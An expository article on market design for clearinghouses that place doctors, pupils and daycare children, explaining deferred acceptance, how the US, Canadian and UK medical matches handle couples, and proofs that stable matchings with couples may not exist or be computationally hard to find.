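# Matching and allocation when applicants care where their partners, siblings and friends are placed

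## Matching clearinghouses and applicants who care about each other

A matching clearinghouse is a central body that collects ranked lists from applicants and from the institutions they apply to, then computes who goes where. Clearinghouses place new doctors in hospitals and children in public schools and daycare centres. They rely on ranked lists because prices do not sort people in these markets. A school place is free, and a hospital job comes with a set salary. Most of the theory behind clearinghouses assumes that each applicant cares only about their own placement. That assumption is a poor fit for two married doctors, or for a parent who has to drop off two children in the morning.

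The American match for medical residencies, the first posts doctors take after their medical degrees, has run since 1952. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which runs it, reports in *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026) that 53,373 people registered in 2026 and 48,050 submitted a rank-order list, for 44,344 positions. The applicants included 1,258 couples, whose members made up about one in twenty of the people who submitted lists.

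Before the clearinghouse, hospitals competed for residents by hiring earlier and earlier, and by 1945 they customarily hired them almost two years before graduation (Roth 2007, *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*). Medical schools then agreed to withhold information about students until a fixed date. This stopped hiring from moving earlier, but when a candidate turned a hospital down, its next choices had often already taken jobs elsewhere. Hospitals responded by requiring candidates to accept or refuse offers immediately. After a few years of this, the medical associations agreed to a clearinghouse.

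### Deferred acceptance, round by round

Gale and Shapley proposed the standard algorithm, deferred acceptance, in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013). Roth later showed that by 1962 the residency match had been using an equivalent procedure, with hospitals making the offers, for a decade. In the version where applicants propose, everyone first applies to their top choice. Each hospital provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to the next hospital on their lists, and each hospital compares the new applicants with those it already holds, again keeping the ones it ranks highest, up to its capacity. When no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply, the provisional places become final.

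A small market, which Roth describes in terms of men and women, shows the algorithm at its most laborious. Three applicants want places at three hospitals, each of which has one place.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amy | Lake | North | Hill |
| Ben | North | Lake | Hill |
| Cara | North | Lake | Hill |
| North Hospital | Amy | Ben | Cara |
| Lake Hospital | Cara | Amy | Ben |
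| Hill Hospital | Amy | Ben | Cara |

| Round | Applications | Rejections | Places held afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amy to Lake; Ben and Cara to North | North rejects Cara | Amy at Lake, Ben at North |
| 2 | Cara to Lake | Lake rejects Amy | Cara at Lake, Ben at North |
| 3 | Amy to North | North rejects Ben | Cara at Lake, Amy at North |
| 4 | Ben to Lake | Lake rejects Ben | Cara at Lake, Amy at North |
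| 5 | Ben to Hill | None | Cara at Lake, Amy at North, Ben at Hill |

Ben is matched to his last choice of the three hospitals. North has Amy and Lake has Cara, and each hospital ranks the applicant it has above Ben, so neither would agree to take him instead. Economists call a matching like this stable, meaning that everyone finds it acceptable and no blocking coalition exists. A blocking coalition is a set of applicants and institutions that would all rather be matched with each other than keep what they have. When applicants care only about their own placements, it is enough to check coalitions of one applicant and one hospital.

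Stability can leave applicants worse off. If Amy and Cara swapped, both would have their first choice and Ben would be no worse off. But Ben and North would then block the new matching, because Ben wants North and North ranks him above Cara.

The case for requiring stability anyway is mostly historical. After their markets unravelled in the 1960s, regions of the British National Health Service set up their own clearinghouses, each with a different algorithm. Roth found that the clearinghouses producing unstable matchings had largely failed, while those producing stable ones had survived. He acknowledges that the regions also differed in other ways, so he and a colleague compared the two kinds of algorithm in laboratory experiments.

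Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez's *School Choice* (2003) treats school places as objects to hand out, because public schools don't have preferences over pupils as hospitals do over doctors. It replaces the hospital's ranking with a priority order set by law or local policy. This order may favour children who live in the attendance area or have a sibling already at the school, with a lottery to break ties. A pupil has justified envy if she prefers a place held by someone with lower priority at that school. If we read the hospital rows of the table as priorities, Ben's grievance after the swap is justified envy. Deferred acceptance produces a matching without justified envy, and every pupil likes it at least as well as any other such matching.

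Whether the swap should be forbidden depends on what a priority entitles a pupil to. *School Choice* also describes an alternative, the top trading cycles mechanism, which treats a priority as an opportunity that pupils may trade. Amy has the highest priority at North and Cara has the highest at Lake, so they trade, and Ben's envy does not prevent it. A priority can also be interpreted as a right to attend ahead of anyone with a lower priority, which *A Unified Theory of School Choice* (2025) calls the stronger interpretation. Under that interpretation, the swap wrongs Ben.

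### Four guarantees

With self-interested applicants and no ties in anyone's ranking, deferred acceptance comes with four guarantees.

A stable matching always exists. Gale and Shapley proved this by showing that the algorithm's output is stable. Suppose Ben prefers North to the place he got. Then he must have applied to North earlier, and North must have turned him away for someone it ranked higher. After that, North only replaced its applicant with someone it ranked higher still, so it prefers the applicant it ended up with to Ben.

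The algorithm also finds the matching quickly. With *n* applicants, *n* one-place hospitals and complete lists, it needs at most *n*² − 2*n* + 2 rounds. When *n* is 3, the limit is five rounds, which the market above reaches. When *n* is 1,000, the limit is 998,002 rounds, which a computer can run quickly, whereas the number of ways to pair the applicants with the hospitals has more than 2,500 digits.

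Under deferred acceptance, no applicant can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the others do. Economists call such a mechanism strategy-proof. Boston's earlier school procedure was not. It assigned places permanently on the basis of first choices, then considered second choices for the places left. On the lists above, Amy would get Lake and Ben would get North. Cara would find both full and be placed at Hill, even though she has the highest priority at Lake. She would have got Lake if she had falsely listed it first. Under deferred acceptance, Cara loses nothing by listing North first, because Lake still considers her by her priority when she applies there later. Boston switched to deferred acceptance for pupils entering in September 2006, and Roth describes strategy-proofness as the central issue in the decision.

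Reporting preferences truthfully is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for the side that proposes. Roth proved that no mechanism that always produces a stable matching can guarantee this for both applicants and hospitals.

The last guarantee, the rural hospitals theorem, is that every stable matching places the same applicants and fills the same number of positions at each hospital. The name comes from the question of whether a different algorithm could send more doctors to rural hospitals in the United States, which often fail to fill their positions. No algorithm can do this if the matching has to be stable.

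The proof is short when each hospital has one place. Let A be the matching produced by applicant-proposing deferred acceptance, and let B be any other stable matching. Every applicant likes A at least as well as B, so anyone who has a place in B also has one in A. A is the worst stable matching for each hospital, so any hospital that fills its place in A also fills it in B. A therefore has at least as many placed applicants as B and at most as many filled hospitals. These two numbers are equal within each matching, so A and B must place the same applicants and fill the same hospitals. Roth's general version allows hospitals several places, provided that replacing one recruit with a higher-ranked one always gives the hospital a group it prefers. Under that condition, a hospital with an empty place in one stable matching also gets exactly the same applicants in all of them.

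### When one placement depends on another

If Ben, who ends up at Hill, had listed only Hill, Amy would have gone to Lake and Cara to North in the first round, each to her first choice, and the algorithm would have stopped. Ben would still have been placed at Hill, so this doesn't violate strategy-proofness, which assumes that he cares only about his own placement. But if Amy is his sister and he is glad when she does well, he does better by submitting the false list.

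Couples want something more specific, which is usually to live in the same place. Take Dana and Eli, both looking for residencies, with one suitable programme for each of them in Boston and one for each in Chicago. They would like Boston best. If they cannot both work there, they would move to Chicago together. Failing that, one of them will take the Boston job and the other will come along without a post. They will not live in two cities. Their joint preferences, meaning their ranking over combinations of placements, fit on four lines:

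| Rank | Dana | Eli |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Boston | Boston |
| 2 | Chicago | Chicago |
| 3 | Boston | No match |
| 4 | No match | Boston |

Two separate lists cannot express this. If both of them list both cities, the clearinghouse may send Dana to Boston and Eli to Chicago, the outcome they most want to avoid. If either of them leaves out Chicago, they can no longer go there together, and the same holds for Boston. Chicago is the best Eli can do if Dana is there too, but if Dana is in Boston he would rather have no job at all. Economists call this a complementarity, meaning that one member's placement is worth more, or is only worth having, if the other gets a suitable one. The opposite case is responsive preferences, under which a better placement for one member is always better for the pair as long as the other's placement stays the same.

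Lists of pairs grow quickly with the number of programmes. In an example from CaRMS, the Canadian counterpart of the NRMP, each partner applies to five programmes, and the couple's joint list has 35 lines, made up of 25 pairs of programmes and ten lines on which one partner goes unmatched.

Joint lists make the form longer, and they also disrupt deferred acceptance partway through. Suppose programmes in Boston are provisionally holding Dana and Eli, and Eli's programme then drops him for an applicant it prefers. The couple moves to the second line of its list, so Dana withdraws from a hospital that would have kept her and may already have rejected another applicant to hold her place. That hospital is now worse off than it was a round earlier. The proof that a stable matching exists relies on hospitals never becoming worse off as the algorithm runs, and when couples apply together, a stable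 matching may not exist.

### Couples, families and networks of friends

People can depend on each other's placements in quite different patterns, and a rule that copes with one pattern may be useless for another.

Each person belongs to at most one couple, each couple agrees on a single ranking, and other couples matter to them only as competitors for places. Partners do not need the same employer, since two hospitals across town are usually close enough.

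Families with several children at school resemble couples, except that many districts give priority to a child whose older brother or sister already attends the school. This priority does not help a family that has just moved to town, because both children apply at once and neither has a place yet. *Family ties* (Dur, Morrill and Phan, 2022) studies this situation in Wake County, North Carolina, where siblings applying together made up 19.5% of applicants to the district's magnet schools (public schools with special programmes that take pupils from across the district) in 2018. By comparison, applicants in couples made up 4.1% of the residency match in the mid-1990s.

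Such a family can't be treated as one applicant who takes up two seats because, as Dur and colleagues point out, the children apply to different grades, and each grade has its own capacity and priority order. Most free seats are in the entry grades, since the previous year's pupils already fill most of the seats in other grades. A girl starting sixth grade may be near the top of her queue while her brother in third grade is far down a queue for two or three seats. The school can admit both children only if each ranks high enough in the queue for their own grade.

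*Daycare Matching with Siblings* (2026) distinguishes households that insist on one daycare centre for all their children from those that will accept different centres. Parents in the second group have to weigh the total travelling distance for each possible pair of centres.

Groups of friends are harder to treat as a single joint applicant, because friendships overlap. Ben may be friends with Amy and Cara, who do not know each other. A joint applicant that included Ben and his friends would also have to include Amy's other friends, their friends, and eventually most of the town. A ranking over combinations of placements would then have to cover everyone's placement at once.

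Researchers get round this by asking for less. In *Keeping Your Friends Close*, Elkind, Tsang and colleagues (2020) model a village allocating building plots to buyers who already know each other, some of them siblings, based on a real case. Each buyer *i* puts a value between 0 and 1 on every plot, and a weight φ*ᵢⱼ* on having friend *j* next door. The buyer's utility is the value of their own plot plus the weights of any friends on adjoining plots. A buyer who values their plot at 0.6, with one friend of weight 0.3 next door and another of weight 0.5 at the far end of the village, has a utility of 0.9. The weights need not be mutual, so *j* may care much less about living beside *i*. A weight above 1 means that having the friend next door matters more to the buyer than any plot could.

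The second part of that sum is an externality, an effect of one person's placement on another person's welfare. *Peer Effects and Stability in Matching Markets* (2011) also derives applicants' concern for each other from a social network, in a model meant for settings such as college admissions and student housing. In either model, one person's move can make several others better or worse off, even though they have not moved and never applied as a group.

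## How residency matches let couples apply together

For its first two decades, the American residency match had few couples among its applicants, because almost all new doctors were men. Women made up 8% of US medical graduates in 1967–68 and 21% ten years later, and by then some new graduates were married to each other. According to *Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2013), many of these couples felt that the match served them badly, and from the 1970s on, significant numbers of them looked for jobs outside it.

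### Why couples left, and what changed in 1983

The match had a procedure for couples, though not a good one. A couple named one partner as its "leading member" and submitted a separate list for each partner. The leading member went through the match as if single. The clearinghouse then edited the other partner's list, deleting every position outside the community where the leading member had been matched, and matched the other partner using the positions that remained.

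Suppose Dana and Eli had applied this way, with Dana as the leading member. Boston's surgical programme takes her, which limits Eli's list to Boston. The paediatric programme there has filled its places with people it ranks above him, so he ends up without a job. Both would rather be in Chicago together, and the two Chicago programmes may well prefer the couple to the doctors they were assigned. If so, the couple and the two programmes form a blocking coalition, meaning all four would gain by signing contracts outside the match.

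In 1984, Roth argued that couples were leaving the match mainly because they had no way to report their preferences over pairs of positions. He reasoned from the match's rules, so his argument establishes that couples had a motive to leave and fits what they did, but it doesn't establish how many left for that reason.

Couples could rank pairs of positions for the first time in the 1983 match. The number of applicants taking part as couples rose 45% between 1987 and 1996, from 694 to 1,008, while the total number of applicants rose 23%. Some of that growth probably reflects the rising number of women in medicine rather than the option to rank pairs.

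### The redesign for 1998

In the mid-1990s many students came to believe that the algorithm favoured hospitals and that applicants could gain by misreporting their preferences. These concerns had little to do with couples, but they led the American Medical Student Association and Ralph Nader's Public Citizen Health Research Group to call for a change. In autumn 1995 the NRMP's board commissioned a new algorithm and a study comparing it with the old one. Roth designed the new algorithm with Elliott Peranson of National Matching Services, a Toronto company, and they describe the work in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999). The board voted for the new algorithm in May 1997, and the match first used it in March 1998.

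Couples prevented the designers from simply having applicants propose instead of hospitals, as they could have done if all applicants had been single. Couples had already complicated the old algorithm. Roth (1996) explained in *Interim Report #1*, his preliminary design for the NRMP, that when hospitals make the offers, a couple can't tell which ones to refuse until both partners have received all their offers. The old algorithm therefore worked in three phases. Hospitals first made offers in the usual way, and couples could hold on to many of them until late in the process. The program then searched the result for blocking coalitions. In the last phase, it removed these one at a time, with couples making some of the proposals.

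Roth took that repair phase as the model for the whole of the new algorithm.

### The Roth-Peranson algorithm

The algorithm starts with every position empty and admits applicants one at a time. After each admission, it rearranges people until no blocking coalition remains among those admitted so far, then admits the next applicant. The matching is stable once everyone has been admitted.

In a small example market, each programme has one place. Hal is a surgeon who prefers Boston but would accept Denver. Dana and Eli have the same joint list as before. A second couple, Fay and Gus, list only one pair of posts, radiology in Boston for Fay and paediatrics in Boston for Gus. Boston Surgery ranks Dana above Hal, and Boston Paediatrics ranks Gus above Eli.

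| Step | What happens | Places held afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Hal enters and applies to Boston Surgery | Hal at Boston Surgery |
| 2 | Dana and Eli enter and apply to their Boston pair; Boston Surgery drops Hal for Dana | Dana and Eli in Boston |
| 3 | Hal goes down his list and gets Denver | Dana and Eli in Boston, Hal in Denver |
| 4 | Fay and Gus enter; Boston Paediatrics drops Eli for Gus, and Dana withdraws from Boston Surgery | Fay and Gus in Boston, Hal in Denver |
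| 5 | Dana and Eli go down their joint list and get the Chicago pair | Fay and Gus in Boston, Dana and Eli in Chicago, Hal in Denver |
| 6 | The algorithm rechecks Boston Surgery, and Hal moves there from Denver | Fay and Gus in Boston, Dana and Eli in Chicago, Hal at Boston Surgery |

Ordinary deferred acceptance has no step 6, because it never needs to go back to a rejected applicant. In this example, Boston Surgery rejected Hal in favour of Dana and then lost her. If the algorithm stopped after step 5, Hal and Boston Surgery would block the matching. Dana and Eli would like to go back to Boston too, but only together, and Boston Paediatrics still prefers Gus to Eli.

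In a real match many such chains are under way at once, so the algorithm keeps two waiting lists. The first contains applicants who have lost their places. When a couple's application pushes out two people, the algorithm deals with one immediately and puts the other on this list. The second contains programmes that have lost someone through a withdrawal. After clearing the first list, the algorithm takes a programme off the second, finds everyone who would rather be there and whom the programme would rather have, and lets them apply again from the top of their preference lists. When both waiting lists are empty, the next applicant enters.

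Without couples or other links between positions, both lists always end up empty, and the result is the same as that of applicant-proposing deferred acceptance. With couples, the algorithm may never finish. When a partner withdraws from a place, rechecking that place can start a chain of moves that ends with the same partner withdrawing from it again, and the chain repeats. The designers therefore added a loop detector, which logs who withdrew from which position and treats entries that keep recurring as a sign of a loop.

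The algorithm may loop because no stable matching exists, or only because of the order in which it handles people, in which case a different order can break the loop. Even when a stable matching exists, the algorithm is not guaranteed to find it. Klaus, Massó and Klijn show in *Some Things Couples always wanted to know about stable matchings* that this can happen even when couples have responsive preferences.

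### Testing the order of entry

When all applicants are single, the order in which the algorithm processes them does not affect the result. With couples it might, and an applicant who got a worse placement because of that order would have a fair complaint. The theory gave no estimate of the effect's size, so Roth and Peranson measured it using the lists that applicants and programmes submitted in 1993, 1994 and 1995.

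The old algorithm handled programmes in ascending order of their code numbers. Reversing that order made the most difference in 1994, when it changed the result for four of 22,353 applicants.

Tests of the new algorithm varied three things. Couples entered before the single applicants, after them, or mixed in with them. Applicants entered in ascending or descending order of their code numbers. When the algorithm rechecked a programme, it considered the interested applicants in order, starting with either the programme's favourite or its least favourite. In two-thirds of the cases the matching was identical to the baseline, and in most of the others only two applicants got a different result. The largest difference affected 12 of 22,937 applicants, after a couple got a worse match and set off a chain of displacements. This happened in two of the 18 cases, with the same 12 people each time.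 Every version found a stable matching in every year.

The order in which applicants entered did affect how much processing the algorithm needed. It encountered the fewest loops when couples entered last, as Roth had suspected in his 1996 report. If couples enter first, all the early provisional matches are couples, so displacing one person also removes their partner from a position. The designers chose to admit all single applicants by code number and then all couples by the lower of the partners' two codes. They decided against a random order so that anyone with the lists could reproduce the match exactly.

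These tests cover three years of one market in which about 4% of applicants belonged to couples, so they provide little evidence about markets where couples are common. More recent data from the same market are consistent with their results. *Early vs Single Match in the Transition to Residency* reran the algorithm on NRMP data from 2014 to 2021 and compared the output with the actual matches. Fewer than 0.05% of applicants in obstetrics and gynaecology got a different result, which the paper attributes to couples and arbitrary choices of order.

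Replacing the old algorithm with the new one would have changed the match of about one applicant in a thousand, or between 14 and 21 a year, over the five years of lists that Roth and Peranson compared. In 1993, all 16 affected applicants would have done better under the new algorithm. In 1994, 11 would have done better and 9 worse. In a market without couples or other links between positions, no applicant could have done worse.

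Student organisations lobbied for the change anyway, and the board adopted it unanimously. Part of the argument was that the few people affected might care a great deal. A programme may see little difference between its 7th and 17th choices, but an applicant knows whether she would rather live in Seattle or Miami. More than 40 clearinghouses have since used the algorithm, according to Kojima and colleagues. One places trainee psychologists, who until the late 1990s received their offers by telephone within a few hours. Under that system, one partner might have to answer an offer on the spot without knowing whether the other had one.

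### Lists of pairs in the United States and Canada

Under the rules in the NRMP's *Couples in the Match*, any two applicants in the same match can register as a couple. They don't have to be married or romantically involved, so two friends can register together, but three cannot. Each partner enters a ranked list of programs, both lists must have the same number of lines, and the algorithm pairs them line by line. If Dana and Eli register as a couple, the programs on their fourth lines together form their fourth choice. The couple gets the first pair of programs at which both partners can have a place.

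Either partner can enter a "No Match" code on a line, which means they will go without a post if the other gets the programme on that line. The third and fourth lines of Dana and Eli's list need this code. The NRMP advises putting such lines at the bottom of the list to give both partners the best chance of a job.

Couples don't have to tell the clearinghouse where programmes are or why they like a particular pair. They can rank two jobs in one city above two better jobs a thousand miles apart, or the other way round. They can submit any strict ranking of their own placements, including one with complementarities, as long as it fits within the 300-line limit. Couples also pay $30 for each programme a partner ranks beyond the first 20, and extra for lists of 100 lines or longer.

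The American form handles the first year of training badly. Some residencies, known as advanced programmes, start in the second year, and applicants to them attach a supplemental list of preliminary programmes for the year before. The algorithm processes each partner's supplemental list separately, after it has matched the couple to a pair on the main list. A couple can therefore get advanced posts in the same city but have to spend the preceding year apart. They can't ask to be in the same city that year without choosing the city in advance, and if they restrict their supplemental lists to one area, they risk finding no first-year post there.

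If a couple can't be matched to any pair of programs on their list, both partners go unmatched. The algorithm does not then try to match them individually, so a couple willing to take jobs in different cities has to include those combinations on the list.

A 35-line example from CaRMS, the Canadian clearinghouse, shows how a couple can rank their favourite pairs of programmes first and then fall back on their individual rankings. The first ten lines contain the pairs the couple likes best, such as those in the same area. The other 25 contain every remaining pair, plus the lines on which one partner goes unmatched, ordered by the first partner's ranking and then by the second's. If none of the first ten pairs is available, each partner gets the best programme that will have them. For example, if the first partner can do no better than a third choice and the second can have a first choice,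 they match on line 19. If no programme will take the first partner, the second still gets their first choice, on line 31.

The American form limits the number of lines a couple can submit. If each partner ranks *n* programmes, the couple needs *n*² lines to list every pair and another 2*n* for the outcomes in which one partner is unmatched. With sixteen programmes each, the couple needs 288 lines, which fits, but with seventeen they need 323, which is over the limit.

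Canada's other rules for couples are close to the American ones. Each partner submits their own list, and both lists must have the same number of lines. If one partner withdraws, fails to submit a list or doesn't correctly name the other, CaRMS requires the remaining partner to submit an individual list to take part. Both clearinghouses let couples return to individual status until the deadline for lists.

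### Linked applications in the United Kingdom

British medical graduates enter the Foundation Programme, a two-year training programme. The UK Foundation Programme Office (UKFPO) allocates places through 18 regional foundation schools. Couples there fill in a much simpler form. According to UKFPO's *Applying to the 2027 Foundation Programme* (2026), every applicant ranks all 18 schools, and two applicants who want the same school can link their applications, but both must rank the schools in the same order.

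There are 324 ways to place two people in 18 schools, but a linked pair can rank only the 18 that put them in the same school. They can't ask for neighbouring schools as a second choice. They also have no equivalent of the "No Match" line to show that they would rather have one job between them than live apart. Dana and Eli could express only the first two lines of their list.

The allocation is also different, because foundation schools do not rank applicants. According to UKFPO's *Allocation to a Foundation School*, a computer gives each applicant a rank that does not depend on performance at medical school, then works down the ranking twice. On the first pass, applicants get a place only if their first-choice school still has one. On the second, those without a place get one at the highest school on their list that has room.

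The computer considers a linked pair only when it reaches the lower-ranked partner. On the first pass, it places both in their first-choice school if two places are left there, and otherwise skips both. On the second pass, it again waits for the lower-ranked partner's turn, then looks for the highest school on their list with two free places. If there is none, it unlinks the pair and restarts the allocation for all applicants.

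Suppose a popular school fills up with first-choice applicants 80% of the way down a random ranking. Two unlinked applicants who both put it first each have an 80% chance of getting in, and the chance that both do is 64%. A linked pair's chance is also 64%, because they get in exactly when the lower-ranked partner is in the top 80%. Linking therefore doesn't make it harder for both to get their first choice, but it removes the 32% of cases in which only one of them would have got it. In those cases neither linked partner gets in, and they go to another school together if one has room for two.

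As in Boston's old school procedure, the first pass permanently gives places to people who put a school first, so a couple that misses its first choice may find its second already full of applicants with worse ranks. A couple that cares mainly about staying together may do better by putting a less popular school first. No couple can calculate this exactly, because the computer generates the ranks only after the lists have closed.

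Before 2024, applicants had scores instead of computer-generated ranks. The Yorkshire and Humber Deanery's *Linked Applications* says that when two applicants linked, the lower of their scores counted for both. A strong student who linked with a weaker one therefore knew in advance that she was giving up an advantage. Under the current method, partners can't tell beforehand which of them will hold the other back.

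Partners in the same foundation school may still live in different towns, since all of Scotland is a single school. Within a school, applicants rank groups of programmes and then individual programmes, and each school makes its own rules about links. Scotland Foundation School's *Linked applications* (2025) allows a pair to stay linked while the school assigns groups, provided they rank the groups identically and there is room for both. The school then assigns each of them a programme separately. Couples can't link by region, such as the east of Scotland, and may end up in different regions if they rank the groups differently. Peninsula, the school for the far south-west of England, can keep partners together down to the programme. If this requires a change, the Peninsula Foundation School's *Linked Applicants Policy* fixes the lower-ranked partner's position and moves the higher-ranked partner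 to a programme further down their own list.

Other rules can cancel a link before the computer processes it. A student with a child can apply for a guaranteed place at the school nearest her medical school, but if she gets it, her link with another applicant lapses. A link also lapses if either partner accepts a specialised post that includes research or teaching.

In 2026 the new Medical Training (Prioritisation) Act separated some couples by dividing applicants into a priority group and everyone else. The UKFPO's *Linking applications* warned that if the priority group filled the available places, links between the two groups would break. This happened in the main allocation, where all 10,810 applicants who received places belonged to the priority group, according to the UKFPO's *2026 Foundation Programme Allocation*. Linked partners who were both on the reserve list could still go to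 the same school, but only if their ranks put them both in the same later round.

The allocation method stays the same for 2027. Applicants in 2026 could not find out their ranks, but at the end of the 2027 round the UKFPO will email each applicant who still has a place their own rank. Linked partners will then be able to see whose rank decided their turn.

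## Proofs that a stable matching can fail to exist or be hard to find

The American algorithm needs a loop detector partly because a stable matching may not exist when couples take part. This can happen with just two hospitals and three doctors.

### Two hospitals and three doctors

Hospitals *h*₁ and *h*₂ have one place each. A couple, *c*₁ and *c*₂, will accept only *c*₁ at *h*₁ together with *c*₂ at *h*₂. A single doctor, *s*, would take either place but prefers *h*₁. Hospital *h*₁ ranks *c*₁ above *s*, and *h*₂ ranks *s* above *c*₂.

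There are 13 possible assignments, including the one that leaves both jobs unfilled. The couple would refuse the nine that give a job to only one partner or put each partner in the other's job, which leaves four to check.

| Matching | Blocking coalition | Why they would all gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both places empty | *c*₁, *c*₂, *h*₁ and *h*₂ | The couple wants both jobs, and both are free |
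| *c*₁ at *h*₁, *c*₂ at *h*₂ | *s* and *h*₂ | *s* has no job, and *h*₂ ranks *s* above *c*₂ |
| *s* at *h*₂ | *s* and *h*₁ | *s* prefers *h*₁, which has a free place |
| *s* at *h*₁ | *c*₁, *c*₂, *h*₁ and *h*₂ | *h*₁ ranks *c*₁ above *s*, and *h*₂ has a free place |

An algorithm that tries to repair these matchings loops. The couple displaces *s* from *h*₁, and *s* then takes *h*₂ from *c*₂. Since *c*₁ won't work at *h*₁ without *c*₂, *h*₁ becomes empty and *s* moves back to it. The couple can then apply again and displace *s*.

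Everyone in this market has ordinary preferences. Both hospitals could be ranking applicants by the same exam results, with *c*₁ first, *s* second and *c*₂ third, which is how Biró and Klijn (2013) present the example in *Matching with Couples: A Multidisciplinary Survey*. The problem arises because *s* ranks between the two partners, so *c*₁ can always take *h*₁ from *s*, but *c*₂ can never keep *h*₂ if *s* wants it. A second place at *h*₂ would solve the problem, because *c*₂ and *s* could both work there.

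Roth published a proof in 1984 that a market with couples may have no stable matching. Marilda Sotomayor showed the same thing independently in an unpublished note. Roth's example has four hospitals with one place each, two couples and no single doctors. Each couple ranks all 12 ways of taking two of the four jobs, so neither insists on one particular pair. Roth went through the 24 ways of filling the four places and found a blocking coalition for each. There would still be no stable matching if one of the hospitals kept its first choice and reordered the rest of its list in any way.

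A stable matching can also fail to exist when couples mainly want to live in the same region. Biró and Klijn describe a model by Cantala in which couples prefer working in one region to working in two, and share a ranking of the regions. Even with these restrictions, some markets have no stable matching. Large markets can lack one too. If we added 10,000 doctors who all apply to other hospitals to the two-hospital example, the combined market would still have no stable matching.

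### Stable matchings of different sizes

A variant of this example replaces *s* with a second couple, *d*₁ and *d*₂, who also accept only *h*₁ for the first partner and *h*₂ for the second. Hospital *h*₁ ranks *c*₁ above *d*₁, and *h*₂ ranks *d*₂ above *c*₂. This market has two stable matchings, because whichever couple has the jobs can keep them; the other couple could win only one of the two. The *c* couple and *h*₁ are better off in one matching, and the *d* couple and *h*₂ in the other. The couples therefore disagree about which stable matching is best for them, whereas applicants all agree when everyone is single.

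Suppose the *d* couple adds a second choice to its list, *h*₃ for *d*₁ and *h*₄ for *d*₂, where nobody else has applied. If the *c* couple gets *h*₁ and *h*₂, the *d* couple goes to *h*₃ and *h*₄. If the *d* couple gets *h*₁ and *h*₂ instead, the *c* couple is unmatched, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ stay empty. Both matchings are stable, but the first places four doctors and the second places two. The rural hospitals theorem therefore fails when couples take part, and a clearinghouse's choice of algorithm can affect how many doctors get jobs.

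If we bring *s* back, one of these two matchings stops being stable. Suppose *s* applies to *h*₃ and then *h*₄, *h*₃ ranks *d*₁ above *s*, and *h*₄ ranks *s* above *d*₂. If the *c* couple has *h*₁ and *h*₂, then the *d* couple and *s* compete for *h*₃ and *h*₄, which is the two-hospital example again. The only stable matching gives *h*₁ and *h*₂ to the *d* couple and *h*₃ to *s*.

An algorithm that starts by placing the *c* couple at *h*₁ and *h*₂ can't reach this matching by satisfying one blocking coalition at a time. The *d* couple can't displace the *c* couple, because *h*₁ prefers *c*₁, so the algorithm keeps moving *s* and the *d* couple around *h*₃ and *h*₄. To escape this cycle, it would have to remove the *c* couple from both their jobs, but nobody can displace them.

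### Ronn's theorem

Finding a stable matching is harder in a large market than in a small one, because moving a couple can resolve instability in one part of the market and create it in several others. Ronn proved in 1990 that deciding whether a market with couples has a stable matching is NP-complete, even if every hospital has one place and there are no single doctors.

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Stable matching with couples belongs to this class because, given a matching, a computer can go down every preference list and test whether anyone could do better. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one. A polynomial-time method for finding stable matchings with couples would therefore solve thousands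 of problems in scheduling, routing and logic for which nobody has found such a method. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

Hu and Plaxton (2026), in *Hospitals/Residents with Inseparable Couples*, prove that a stable matching can be hard to find when couples insist on working at the same hospital. They start from a standard logic puzzle in which every variable must be set to true or false so that at least one of the three conditions in each clause holds. They turn each puzzle into a matching market that has a stable matching exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

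The pieces of that market resemble the small examples above. For each variable, there is a group of doctors and hospitals with exactly two stable arrangements, one for true and one for false. For each clause, there is a hospital with two places and three doctors who might need them, one for each condition. A doctor whose condition holds gets a job she prefers elsewhere, and otherwise she needs a place at the clause's hospital. When all three conditions fail, three doctors need two places, and the one left over causes a part of the market to have no stable arrangement. The smallest puzzle the method covers has three variables and four clauses, and it produces a market with 79 hospitals and 99 applicants, counting each couple as one.

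Ronn's theorem also has a second proof. Ng and Hirschberg's *Three-dimensional Stable Matching Problems* reaches it through extensions of stable matching to three dimensions.

### Restricted markets that stay hard

Real markets might be simpler than the ones constructed in these proofs, so researchers have looked for restrictions that make the problem easy, but many leave it hard. *Couples can be tractable* (Csáji, Manlove and colleagues, 2023) reports that the problem remains NP-hard when every couple would accept any two different hospitals. It also remains hard when partners apply to entirely separate sets of employers, as when one wants a university post and the other a job in industry. Biró and Klijn describe a proof that it remains hard even when hospitals share a common ranking of doctors. The proof covers markets like the Scottish scheme of the time, in which all hospitals used the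 same scores and a fixed rule combined the partners' individual lists into a joint one.

The problem is NP-hard even with short lists, where there are no single doctors, each hospital has one place and ranks at most two doctors, and each couple lists at most two pairs. Csáji and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time algorithm exists if each couple lists only one pair, correcting an earlier claim that this case was hard too. The two-hospital example, which has no stable matching, belongs to this easy class, so a market can lack a stable matching without being hard to analyse.

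When no stable matching exists, a clearinghouse might look for a matching with as few blocking coalitions as possible. Finding one is hard even when each couple lists only one pair of hospitals. Let *m* be the total number of entries on the hospitals' lists. Csáji and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of *m*^(1−ε) of the minimum, for any ε above zero. A matching in such a market can't have more than *m* blocking coalitions, so this rules out any useful guarantee. Biró and Klijn note that even without requiring stability, it is NP-hard to place as many doctors as possible while respecting the couples' lists.

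McDermid and Manlove (2010), in *Keeping partners together*, proved that deciding whether a stable matching exists is NP-complete even when both members of each couple insist on the same hospital. This holds even though we can then treat each couple as one applicant who takes up two places. The problem remains NP-complete when single doctors list at most three hospitals and couples at most two, and when each hospital has one or two places and ranks at most four doctors.

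### What counts as stable when partners share a hospital

McDermid and Manlove had to define a blocking coalition for the case where both partners want the same hospital. When a hospital has two places, its ranking of individual doctors doesn't determine how it compares a couple with a single doctor, or one couple with another. This problem doesn't arise in the examples above because each hospital has only one place, so all the definitions agree.

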